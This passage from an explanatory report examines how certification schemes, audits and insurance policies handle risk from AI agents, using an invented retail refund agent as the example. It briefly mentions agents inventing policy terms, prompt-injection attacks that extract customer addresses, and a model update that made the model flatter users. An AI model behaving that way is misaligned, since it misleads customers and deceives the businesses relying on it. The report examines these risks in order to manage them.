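The hypothetical refund agent might tell a customer that sale items can be returned within 60 days when the policy allows 30. Trout and colleagues compare how four of the schemes treat made-up answers like this. Three of the report's authors, including lead author Trout, work for AIUC. They disclose this, and they drew only on each standard's published text. Their co-authors checked the section for fairness but took no position on whether AIUC-1 is better.

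- AIUC-1 has a control for invented answers. It prescribes safeguards such as citations that the customer can see and a groundedness filter, which compares an answer with the source the agent retrieved. The agent must also pass outside tests before it gets a certificate.
- NIST's supplement on generative AI names the risk, which it calls confabulation, and recommends ways to measure and reduce it. A company may ignore the recommendations.
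- The matrix behind STAR for AI has no control for invented answers. A general requirement to validate outputs covers them, without prescribing how.
- ISO 42001 does not mention them. Its nearest control tells the company to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI.

The comparison leaves out SOC 2. If the vendor had included processing integrity and written a control on the accuracy of answers, an accountant could test that control. Otherwise the SOC 2 report wouldn't cover the 60-day mistake.

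The comparison favours AIUC-1, though the contrast looks real and is easy to check against the published texts. Trout and colleagues liken the two kinds of standard to checking whether a car has brakes and measuring its stopping distance. A retailer would prefer the second kind of information. They also concede that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the others, and somewhat prone to change.

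A more detailed requirement doesn't necessarily prevent the mistake. If the agent had retrieved last year's policy, which did allow 60 days, a groundedness filter would pass the answer because it matched its source. Citing the policy wouldn't prevent the mistake either, unless the customer noticed the date.

### An AIUC-1 certification from start to finish

If the refund agent's vendor applies for AIUC-1, it starts with scoping, which means deciding what the certificate will cover. *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by Schellman, an audit firm that works on the scheme, suggests starting with the agents that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst possible failures. On that advice, the vendor should put forward the version that makes payments rather than the chatbot that only answers questions.

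Next, AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures with the standard. They help the vendor fill any gaps, which may mean rewriting a policy or building a missing safeguard. For the refund agent, the evidence might include the contract with the model supplier, the payment system's settings and the record of the last stop test.

AIUC then tests the agent itself. According to Schellman, the subjects include hallucinations, prompt injections, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. The number of tests varies. Schellman (2026) cited thousands of adversarial scenarios when announcing its role in the scheme, while KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 technical tests of its own certified platform. As with any red-team exercise, a buyer would learn more from the number of distinct techniques than from the number of tests.

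In the last step, an accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms to the standard. AIUC, not the auditor, issues the certificate. Auditors describe the audit differently. Sensiba, an accounting firm, says that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and controls. These may be the same work, but a buyer who cares about the €200 limit should ask whether the auditor checked the live setting or only a document about it.

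Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* notes that AIUC's certification page gives a typical time of four to eight weeks for the whole process, while its FAQ gives five to ten. Both are short compared with the period most Type 2 reports cover. A first certificate can therefore show how controls worked over several months only if the vendor already had logs from those months and the auditor read them.

After that, AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor reviews the controls every year. If the vendor passes a retest on 1 October and switches to a new language model on 15 October, customers may use an untested combination until January. The invented retailer avoids this because its own policy requires testing every new model version.

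The standard also changes every quarter. The online reference page *AIUC-1* reports that the first update of 2026 modified 26 requirements, sorted evidence into legal, technical, operational and third-party categories, and added a scoping questionnaire based on what the agent can do. The second update focused on agents' permissions, outside suppliers and the security of MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. These areas matter most for an agent with access to a payment system. A certificate from late 2025 predates both updates, so a buyer should ask which quarterly version the vendor met.

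### Who accredits the auditors

AIUC oversees its own certification, AIUC-1, according to the security specialist Lenny Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He contrasts this with ISO 42001, where the certification bodies answer to outside accreditors, and with SOC 2, which the AICPA governs.

Accreditation for ISO 42001 isn't outside approval of an auditor's AIUC-1 work, though some descriptions suggest it is. The *AIUC-1* reference page presents Schellman as an AIUC-1 auditor with ANAB accreditation, but Schellman's own announcement mentions ANAB only in connection with ISO 42001. BSI likewise advertises accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch body RvA, all for ISO 42001. These accreditations count in the firms' favour because they mean the firms have shown an outside body that they can audit a management system.

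The list of auditors is growing. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November.

In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) started letting companies in its registry display an AIUC-1 mark. The Alliance described the scheme's quarterly red-teaming as independent validation, although AIUC runs those tests under its own standard. The Alliance also contributes to AIUC-1.

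In October the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering, which *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Licensed accountants answer to regulators who can take away their licences, so their involvement adds some outside discipline, but it doesn't change who writes AIUC-1.

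### The same company at every step

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most serious question about the scheme and cites Zack Korman, who argues that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser sees the credit rating industry as the closest precedent. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

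Before testing vendors, AIUC also helps them fix their gaps. The general rules for ISO certification bodies forbid them from advising a client on the management system they certify, because they would then be assessing their own work. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor, not an adviser, but that describes Schellman's role and not AIUC's.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, since losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue*, that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". A tester that has to pay for the failures it misses has a reason to look hard for them that an ordinary certification body lacks.

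How strong that reason is depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. Suppose passing a weak agent earns a fee F and raises the expected insured losses on that agent by L. If AIUC insures a share q of the agents it certifies, and keeps a share r of the losses while other insurers take the rest, then leniency pays in the short run when

F > q × r × L.

In an invented example, the fee is €40,000, leniency adds €300,000 in expected losses, and half of the certified agents are insured. If AIUC keeps 10% of the insured losses, leniency costs it €15,000 on average, which is less than the fee. If it keeps half, leniency costs it €75,000, so it does better by being strict. The formula ignores reputation, which gives any certifier a reason to be careful, though it did not keep the rating agencies from being lenient.

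AIUC's reply is therefore plausible, but a buyer can't judge it without knowing q and r. It also applies only to losses the policy covers. If the policy pays for harm to customers but not for the retailer's own overpaid refunds, the insurance gives AIUC no reason to test carefully for overpayment.

Supporters can point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which property insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. Trout and colleagues note that its mark became an informal test of whether equipment was insurable. Kvist draws a comparison with crash tests, which independent bodies carry out instead of carmakers. Insurers fund the best-known American crash-test body, which usually buys the cars itself, whereas companies seeking an AIUC-1 certificate pay for it themselves.

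### Narrow scope and auditors for hire

According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data to include. For example, KPMG announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to achieve AIUC-1 certification, but the certificate covers only one platform, aIQ Capture, and isn't evidence about any other AI that KPMG uses. CFO Dive reports that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, though they may have found minor ones.

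An ISO 42001 certificate may cover only one office or product line, and the company can exclude controls it considers irrelevant if it explains why. The company lists these exclusions in its statement of applicability, which buyers have to request separately.

The vendor's certificate also can't cover what the retailer does with the agent. The retailer writes the refund policy, connects its own order system and sets the limits. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC itself recommended that functionally independent people review important AI uses and reach a conclusion about the specific deployment. It didn't insist on any particular certification framework.

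Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy AIUC-1's safety and society controls, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* words two of the society controls as "implement or document guardrails". This matters little for a refund agent, because it is not expected to help cause a catastrophe.

A more general problem is that the vendor chooses and pays its own auditor under SOC 2, ISO 42001 and AIUC-1. Even a good auditor therefore rates no better than middling for independence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Zeltser adds that auditors compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. A buyer can't change who pays, but can ask whether the vendor has recently changed auditors and why.

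### Whether certificates predict fewer incidents

There is no published evidence that agents certified under any of these schemes cause fewer or less costly incidents than uncertified agents. AIUC-1 and STAR for AI date only from 2025, and ISO 42001 from 2023. Public incident databases also rarely record which agents are certified.

Trout and colleagues cite the history of electrical safety as a reason for optimism. UL introduced a standard in 1996 for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and the American electrical code began to require the device in 1999. Annual home fires involving electrical failure fell by about 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, but much else about houses and appliances changed over that period. The device also does a single job that can be reproduced in a laboratory, unlike an AI agent that talks to strangers.

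Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was easy to get, and sites that people had no other reason to trust gained the most from it. Certificates for AI agents could attract the same sort of applicant if the tests are lax. Strict tests would more likely attract careful vendors, but then a low incident rate among those vendors wouldn't prove that certification made their agents safer.

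A proper comparison would have to be large. Suppose 2% of uncertified agents have a serious incident in a year and certification halves that to 1%. A researcher would need to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An insurer could study fewer agents by using the size of its claims and the agents' test scores. AIUC is well placed to publish such a study because it sees the scores of the agents it certifies and has an interest in the losses of those it insures. A convincing result would help AIUC-1 more than adding another accredited auditor would.

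Until someone does this, a certificate is evidence only that certain people carried out certain checks on a certain agent. It still saves the retailer some work, but it isn't a reason to assume that the agent has a lower error rate.

### How to read a report

Suppose the hypothetical retailer's vendor sends a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate, with a summary of the tests. The retailer runs release 7 of the agent and reads the documents in December 2026.

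| Item | What the documents contain (invented) | What follows for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | SOC 2: the vendor's "customer support platform", for security and confidentiality. AIUC-1: the chat agent without its payment tool. | Neither document covers whether refunds are correct |
| Version | AIUC tested release 5, on an older language model | The results may not apply to release 7 |
| Period | SOC 2: 1 January to 30 June 2026 | No evidence about the five months since |
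| Exceptions | The vendor removed leavers' access late in 2 of 25 cases | Ask whether anyone used that access, and what changed |
| Excluded suppliers | The model supplier and the cloud host | Ask for separate reports on both |
| Latest retest | August 2026 | Ask for the November results, including any failures |

Vendors often cover the months after a SOC 2 period with a "bridge letter", which states that nothing important has changed. The vendor writes the letter and no auditor checks it, so it is a self-declaration.

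An opinion can be favourable despite exceptions, because the accountant may decide that other controls made up for them. Many readers stop at the favourable opinion on the first pages and miss the exceptions. Two late removals of access in a sample of 25 is a failure rate of 8%, but the true rate could be as high as about 23% (at 95% confidence) because the sample is so small. A late removal matters more if the former employee could change the agent's instructions than if they could only read a help page.

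A SOC 2 report can exclude a supplier, which accountants call carving it out. For an AI agent, the excluded supplier may be the company that runs the language model, and many of the agent's mistakes begin in that model. AIUC-1 also has no controls for the model or cloud provider, according to Trout and colleagues.

SOC 2 reports also list what the vendor assumes its customers will do, such as protecting their passwords and reviewing who can change the agent's settings. The accountant's conclusion may depend on customers doing these things. If the retailer has never read the list, it may be relying on a control it was supposed to operate itself.

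Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest because an AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit. In this case, it is more urgent for the retailer to ask the vendor to have the payment tool tested with the release the retailer runs. If the vendor refuses, the retailer has to rely on its own tests for every refund up to €200.

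## What insurers exclude, ask for and price

The hypothetical retailer can also try to pass some of the remaining risk to an insurer. Whether an insurer would pay for the refund agent's mistakes depends on the kind of loss, who suffers it and, increasingly, what the policy says about AI.

### Ordinary policies and silent coverage

A liability policy pays when somebody else makes a claim against the company. It doesn't cover money the company loses through its own mistake, so it won't help a retailer whose AI agent gives away too much. Of the four ordinary policies most likely to matter, only cyber insurance commonly covers some of a company's own losses as well.

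| Policy | What it normally covers | An agent's error it might cover (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel | The agent tells a customer to recharge a wet battery, which catches fire |
| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | Clients' financial losses from negligent work | The agent's vendor sends out a faulty update, and its clients sue |
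| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks, including the cost of responding | An attacker gets the agent to reveal customers' addresses |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims that managers ran or described the company badly | Shareholders say the board exaggerated what the agent would save |

Silent coverage is insurance that covers AI losses only because the policy does not mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. An AI system can also repeat the same error many times. Lyons's example is a badly adjusted vision system on a production line, which can pass thousands of defective items before anyone notices.

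Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage. They suspect that underwriters, who decide whom to insure and on what terms, are too relaxed about it. In a survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, nearly half of respondents thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while in a Deloitte survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and different questions, so the gap is at best weak evidence that underwriters are too relaxed. A company can manage a simple chatbot adequately without being ready for autonomous agents, and underwriters may have turned away the worst applicants.

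When a policy doesn't mention AI, whether it pays usually depends on the legal nature of the claim. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* notes that the same AI system can lead to a claim for employment, privacy or professional negligence, depending on what the claimant alleges. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* adds that a chatbot's false answer might be a professional error, false advertising or a breach of consumer law, and that having several relevant policies doesn't guarantee that any of them will pay.

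### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. It is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO 42001. In January 2026 it introduced three endorsements, which are amendments an insurer can choose to add to a policy. Each removes cover for certain harm "arising out of" generative AI.

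| Endorsement | Policy it amends | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, a separate policy form for goods sold and jobs finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that all three define generative AI as a trained, machine-based system "with the ability to create content or responses". Trout and colleagues note that this definition does not distinguish a program that writes text from an agent that takes actions. A refund agent built on a language model fits the definition even when the harm comes from a payment rather than from anything it wrote.

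The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text. It removes claims based on, arising out of or attributable to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", so the policyholder need not have used AI itself. It also names several kinds of claim:

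- promises made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent
- failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI
- inadequate AI policies or training
- statements about the company's AI plans, capabilities or risks
- breaches of laws that regulate AI, and official demands that the company investigate AI risks

Berkley's definition of AI is close to the one in the EU AI Act. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which probably includes a fraud filter that a retailer has used for years.

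The reach of these exclusions depends largely on the words "arising out of". Shumaker warns that the phrase is broader than business people expect, because AI need not be the only cause of the loss. But Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, written for policyholders, cites the established rule that courts read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover. If a contractor uses AI for one cost estimate and a wall later collapses, the insurer will say that the estimate contributed, while the contractor will blame bad mortar. Insurance Journal quotes the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin as saying that no bellwether case yet shows how courts will interpret the exclusions.

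Their adoption is also hard to measure. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July. They covered 49 states and the District of Columbia, and 2,369 were in force. A filing gives an insurer permission to use a form but doesn't show that any customer's policy contains it. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on the same filings, which don't establish the claim in its headline. The article does name large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, that had filed the standard forms or their own equivalents by April.

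Joe Lam, who helped write the endorsements at Verisk, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

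John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

### A wrong refund, a libel and a data leak

These exclusions are American, so a European retailer would have to check the wording of its own policies. The table assumes that the invented retailer's policies use the American forms.

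| Agent's error (invented) | Policy most likely to pay if silent | Effect of the three ISO endorsements | Effect of Berkley's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays €180 to someone who was owed nothing | None | None | None |
| Promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow, and the customer sues | Professional liability | None | Removes cover |
| Writes that a named courier stole a parcel, and the courier sues | General liability | CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 remove cover; CG 35 08 does not | None on the general liability policy |
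| Shows one customer another's address | Cyber | None on the cyber policy | None on the cyber policy, but removes cover if investors sue the directors |

The overpaid refund is uninsured even without an exclusion, because nobody has a claim against the retailer. If a fraudster had tricked the agent, a crime or cyber policy might apply, but €180 would fall below almost any deductible (the part of a loss the policyholder pays).

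A claim over the chatbot's broken promise would resemble Moffatt's claim against Air Canada. General liability insurance wouldn't normally cover it, because the customer has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. Professional liability insurance might, although insurers often refuse to pay what a company already owes under a contract. Berkley's clause on chatbot promises excludes the claim altogether.

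Suppose the agent copied the libellous accusation from a note by the courier's own depot. The retailer could argue that the libel arose out of the note, and the insurer could argue that it arose out of the agent's reply. A log of what the agent read would establish the facts, but a court would still have to decide what "arising out of" means.

Fenwick calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now, but they may not cover a leak that involves no attacker. Shumaker warns that a policy may cover cyber incidents but not model failures. Before renewing, the retailer should therefore ask its insurer whether an agent's accidental disclosure of an address would be a "security incident" under the policy.

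### Policies that cover AI by name

Affirmative coverage is insurance that names AI losses and covers them on stated terms. According to Trout and colleagues, some insurers add it to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses, and others sell separate policies. In July 2026 the separate policies had limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive, hard to get and often narrow.

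Insurers emphasise different risks, as Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, found from their public materials:

- Munich Re: poor model performance and drift
- Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's market: hallucinations and wider AI liability
- Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC: intellectual property and technology suppliers' errors
- Apollo ibott: liability for autonomous systems
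- Coalition: deepfakes and AI-enabled cyberattacks

The trigger, the event that makes the insurer pay, also differs. Testudo, the start-up that helped count AI lawsuits, sells a claims-made policy, which generally applies to claims that arrive while the policy is in force. According to Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, the policy covers third parties' financial losses from negligent AI errors, defamation and infringement of intellectual property, bodily injury, property damage, and unintended disclosure of protected information. It would suit three of the four errors in the table better than most ordinary policies, but it wouldn't refund the €180.

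Testudo targets companies that use a vendor's AI, such as a customer service chatbot. It does not cover developers that modify a foundation model for a particular application. A retailer that bought its refund agent seems to qualify, but one that built its own would need to ask Testudo whether it is eligible.

Rosanes reports in the August article that no "admitted" product in the United States replaces the cover that the exclusions remove. Admitted insurers hold a licence in the customer's state, and a state fund usually protects their policyholders if the insurer fails. By contrast, when ISO excluded cyber risks, companies could already buy separate cyber policies.

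An affirmative policy can have its own exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures of the upstream model, including outages, defects and hallucinations. This protects the insurer from a fault that affects thousands of customers at once. But it could leave the retailer without cover for the risk it most wanted to insure, since most of a language model's false answers come from the model itself.

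The wording is also hard to apply. If the refund agent promises 60 days for returns when the policy allows 30, the model may have invented the figure or the retailer may have given it last year's policy. Trout and colleagues suggest that the insurer's claims staff rerun the prompt on the model alone and check the retrieved documents and instructions. One rerun proves little because a model can answer differently each time, so the retailer's log of what the agent read is better evidence. A buyer should try to limit the exclusion to outages and faults that affect many customers.

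### What underwriters ask

Trout and colleagues set out what underwriters should want to know about an agent. The table matches seven of their topics to the evidence the invented retailer could offer.

| Recommended topic | Retailer's answer (invented) | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent pays refunds up to €200 by itself | The live setting in the payment system |
| Customer contact | It reads and answers customers' messages | A month's count of conversations |
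| Permissions | It can pay only the account that paid for the order, at most 60 times an hour | An inspection and a refused test refund |
| Human oversight | Staff approve refunds above €200 and reject 1% | The share of planted errors that staff caught |
| Tests | Four errors in 1,000 random requests | Results with the release number and date |
| Incidents and near misses | Controls blocked 11 forbidden payments | The agent's log, matched to the payment provider's record |
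| Response plan | Staff can stop the agent in 45 minutes | A timed, unannounced stop test |

They also want underwriters to ask who is responsible for AI risk, what powers that person has, and whether they can explain basic safeguards such as the rule of two. Underwriters could answer some of these questions more quickly with a certificate that covers the agent in use.

These are recommendations, and insurers' actual requirements vary widely. Testudo promises a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits". AIUC, which employs Trout, insures agents that have passed its own technical tests. Both companies have something to sell, Testudo an easy application and AIUC a certificate. Many ordinary insurers may ask nothing. Trout and colleagues quote a view that portfolio managers don't know their exposure because "they're not asking those questions and they have no data".

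That may be changing. National Law Review advises policyholders to watch for questions about AI on application forms, and Shumaker expects underwriters to ask more often about testing, human review, access controls and incident response. Both are law firms' advice to clients, which is weaker evidence than an insurer's application form.

The answers need care, because an insurer may be able to reduce or refuse a payment if the applicant misstated something important. Suppose the retailer writes that "a person approves every refund above €200". That is false, because two of the 412 such refunds in the invented November records lacked a matching earlier approval. It would be much safer to write, "Our policy requires prior approval above €200, and we found two exceptions in November." If the retailer raises the limit to €500 mid-year, it should also tell the insurer. National Law Review warns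 that even a diligent answer may be out of date before the next renewal.

### A worked premium

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for pricing:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The system term adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards, and the sector term for the kind of business. Accumulation is an extra charge for losses that may hit many customers at once.

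| Input | Value (invented) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | €80 per wrong decision | Average loss in the retailer's sampled errors |
| Probability | 0.5% | Error rate in the same samples |
| Exposure | 240,000 requests a year | The retailer's own count |
| System | 0.9 | A guess at the value of its safeguards |
| Sector | 1 | A guess that retail is an average risk |
| Accumulation | 1.2 | A guess |
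| Profit margin | 20% | The insurer's choice |

The expected loss is €80 × 0.005 × 240,000 = €96,000 a year. Multiplying by 0.9 and 1.2 gives €103,680, and dividing by 0.8 gives a premium of €129,600. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the margin would also have to cover brokers and claims staff.

Only the number of requests is firmly known. The error rate is measured, but a small sample leaves a wide range.

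| Errors found (invented) | 95% range for the error rate | Resulting premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in one month's sample of 400 | 0.06% to 1.8% | About €16,000 to €470,000 |
| 24 in a year's samples, 4,800 in all | 0.32% to 0.74% | About €83,000 to €193,000 |

The safeguards discount may count the same benefit twice. If the retailer measured its 0.5% error rate with every safeguard on, the rate already reflects them. The discount makes sense only for safeguards against losses that the sample missed, such as attacks. Trout and colleagues want larger discounts for designs that keep untrusted text away from the agent's decisions than for filters that an inventive attacker can get past. In this example, the 10% discount is worth €14,400 a year, which the retailer can compare with the safeguard's cost.

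A more basic problem is that the retailer has little reason to pay €129,600 to insure these losses. It makes about 1,200 wrong decisions a year, and if the errors are independent and the rate is steady, their total cost will be predictable, rarely more than €10,000 away from €96,000. A deductible of €1,000 per claim would leave all of these losses uncovered anyway.

Insurance is more useful against a rare, large loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a data leak that costs €2 million. The expected annual loss is €20,000, and the same adjustments give a premium of €27,000. That could be good value for a company that couldn't easily cover a €2 million loss, but the 1% is a pure guess.

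Trout and colleagues suggest using performance tests to estimate how likely a loss is and red teaming to estimate how severe it could be at worst. A real attacker might do more damage than the testers did, so a spending cap gives the insurer a firmer upper limit on payouts, but it doesn't limit the cost of a leak.

### Losses that arrive together

Insurers can usually count on one customer's bad luck being offset by others' good luck. This works less well when customers share a model provider, and Leung and colleagues consider the concentration of foundation models the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover. Trout and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI released in 2025 and withdrew about a week later. If refund agents had depended on that model, many might have become too generous on the same day.

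Many policyholders could also have losses at the same time because of an outage at one of the three big cloud companies, a flaw in a widely used tool, or a court ruling that makes every deployer liable for something new. The risk is lower because model providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that in any year there is a probability q of a shared failure, which raises the average loss per customer from A to B. As the number of customers grows, their separate ups and downs cancel out, but the variance of the average loss never falls below

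q(1−q)(B−A)².

An insurer might have thousands of customers like the invented retailer, each losing €96,000 in a normal year. In 2% of years, a model they all use fails and each loses €1 million instead. The standard deviation of the average loss per customer is then about €127,000, and adding customers does not reduce it.

The average loss over all years rises to about €114,000, or 1.19 times the normal loss, so an accumulation charge of 1.2 would just cover the shared failure in the long run. But in a year when that failure happened, the insurer would owe each customer €1 million after collecting €129,600 from each, so it would also need a lot of capital or reinsurance. This is why insurers keep limits low and exclude large upstream failures.

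### Pricing from the agent's actions

Two retailers with the same agent can face very different losses, depending on what the agent may do and what it handles. Xu and colleagues therefore propose pricing each "episode", which combines the customer, the task and the trace (the recorded sequence of the agent's actions).

Their method has three steps. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It then scores the action on whether anyone can reverse it, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the task, and how clearly the loss could be traced to it. Reversibility counts most, and an action that only reads data gets a score of zero. Finally, the software combines the scores with the customer's assets and the contract terms to estimate the insurer's expected payment:

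p × v × (1−ρ) × the average of min(max(S−D, 0), C).

Here p is the chance of a claim, v is how clearly the loss can be attributed to the agent, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the policy limit. For a 1% chance of a €50,000 loss, with v = 0.8, ρ = 10%, a €5,000 deductible and a limit above €45,000, the insurer expects to pay 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × €45,000 = €324.

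The researchers tested trace-based pricing on 25,000 simulated episodes with four types of customer. A single price for everyone differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode, compared with $569 for trace-based prices. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial companies received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. In the simulation, the overcharged customers left, which raised the price for those who remained.

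The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the "true" losses came from rules that used the same traces and customer details as the trace-based prices, so those prices were bound to fit well. Experts reviewed 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295, which supports the rules but not the loss amounts. Xu and colleagues say their results help to compare policies but don't provide final insurance rates. On 5,000 real coding traces, their risk score ranked a riskier trace above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

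The results on control are more useful. On 1,000 real coding traces, again with scenario-based losses, the researchers used the score to decide when to check an action before it took effect. This cut the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes by 72% and required reviews of 18.8% of episodes. A panel of AI reviewers needed 51.3% for the same protection. Accurate pricing alone did not reduce those worst losses, because a premium only moves the cost to someone else.

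Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined role and fixed permissions, because an insurer can't compare the histories of agents that do anything they are asked. The method therefore applies to the hypothetical refund agent, but not to the general office agent that drafts emails one day and ranks job applicants the next.

### Whether insurers reduce harm

Insurers can require safeguards, give discounts for them and help customers after an incident. Trout and colleagues argue that cyber insurance shows this works. Their main evidence is the loss ratio, here the share of premiums spent on claims and legal defence. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the quartile with the lowest ratios was consistently more than 20% below the market. When ransomware surged, the gap between the lowest and highest quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020.

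This is weak evidence that insurers prevent losses. The best quarter of 20 groups is only five, selected because their losses were low. Even if all 20 had been equally skilled, luck alone would have produced a best and a worst quarter, and a more volatile year would have widened the gap. An insurer can also lower its ratio without preventing any harm, by charging more or turning risky customers away. The low ratios the report cites for specialist insurers with strong prevention services, such as Beazley, are more persuasive, but careful selection of customers could also explain them.

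A survey of German businesses comes closer to measuring harm. It found that cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies, compared with about 250% across the economy. Insured companies may have been more careful to begin with, so we can't credit insurance with the whole difference.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt cyber insurers have improved security. One reason is that insurance can encourage crime, since a thief may demand a larger ransom from a company whose insurer will pay. That objection applies to attacks on a refund agent but not to the agent's own errors. The main danger with errors is that the retailer checks fewer decisions once an insurer covers the losses, and a deductible reduces that temptation.

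The best precedent in the report comes from medicine, where American insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims data, worked out what had gone wrong and developed safer practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though drugs and equipment also improved. AI insurers have not yet pooled their data, and Trout and colleagues expect many to keep it private for a pricing advantage. A single insurer could still test whether hourly payment caps reduce losses by offering a random half of its customers a discount for using them and comparing the two groups.

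## What business partners ask for

A business partner has to decide whether to buy an agent or connect its systems to one, whereas an insurer can charge extra for risks it can't assess. The invented retailer asks its vendor for evidence about the refund agent, and the payment company asks the retailer for evidence too.

### What a buyer can find in public

Public documents are the easiest place to start, but they often lack safety information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Eight of its 45 fields for each agent concerned safety, and it found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across all agents. Enterprise platforms, on which a company might build a refund agent, had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty compared with 44% for chat assistants.

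Only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself and not just its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies counts only two.) By comparison, 25 had at least one compliance document. Buyers are therefore more likely to find evidence of compliance, such as a SOC 2 logo on a vendor's website, than safety test results for the agent.

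Nearly all the agents ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A retailer that keeps a second vendor's agent in reserve should check that the backup doesn't depend on the same model as the main agent.

An empty field in the index doesn't mean the vendor did no testing. The researchers read public documents and tried some demos but did not test the agents. They wrote "None found" when they found no information and "None" only when they confirmed that something was absent. They recorded features of the agent, not the underlying model, so a vendor that relied on its model supplier's tests would get little credit. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

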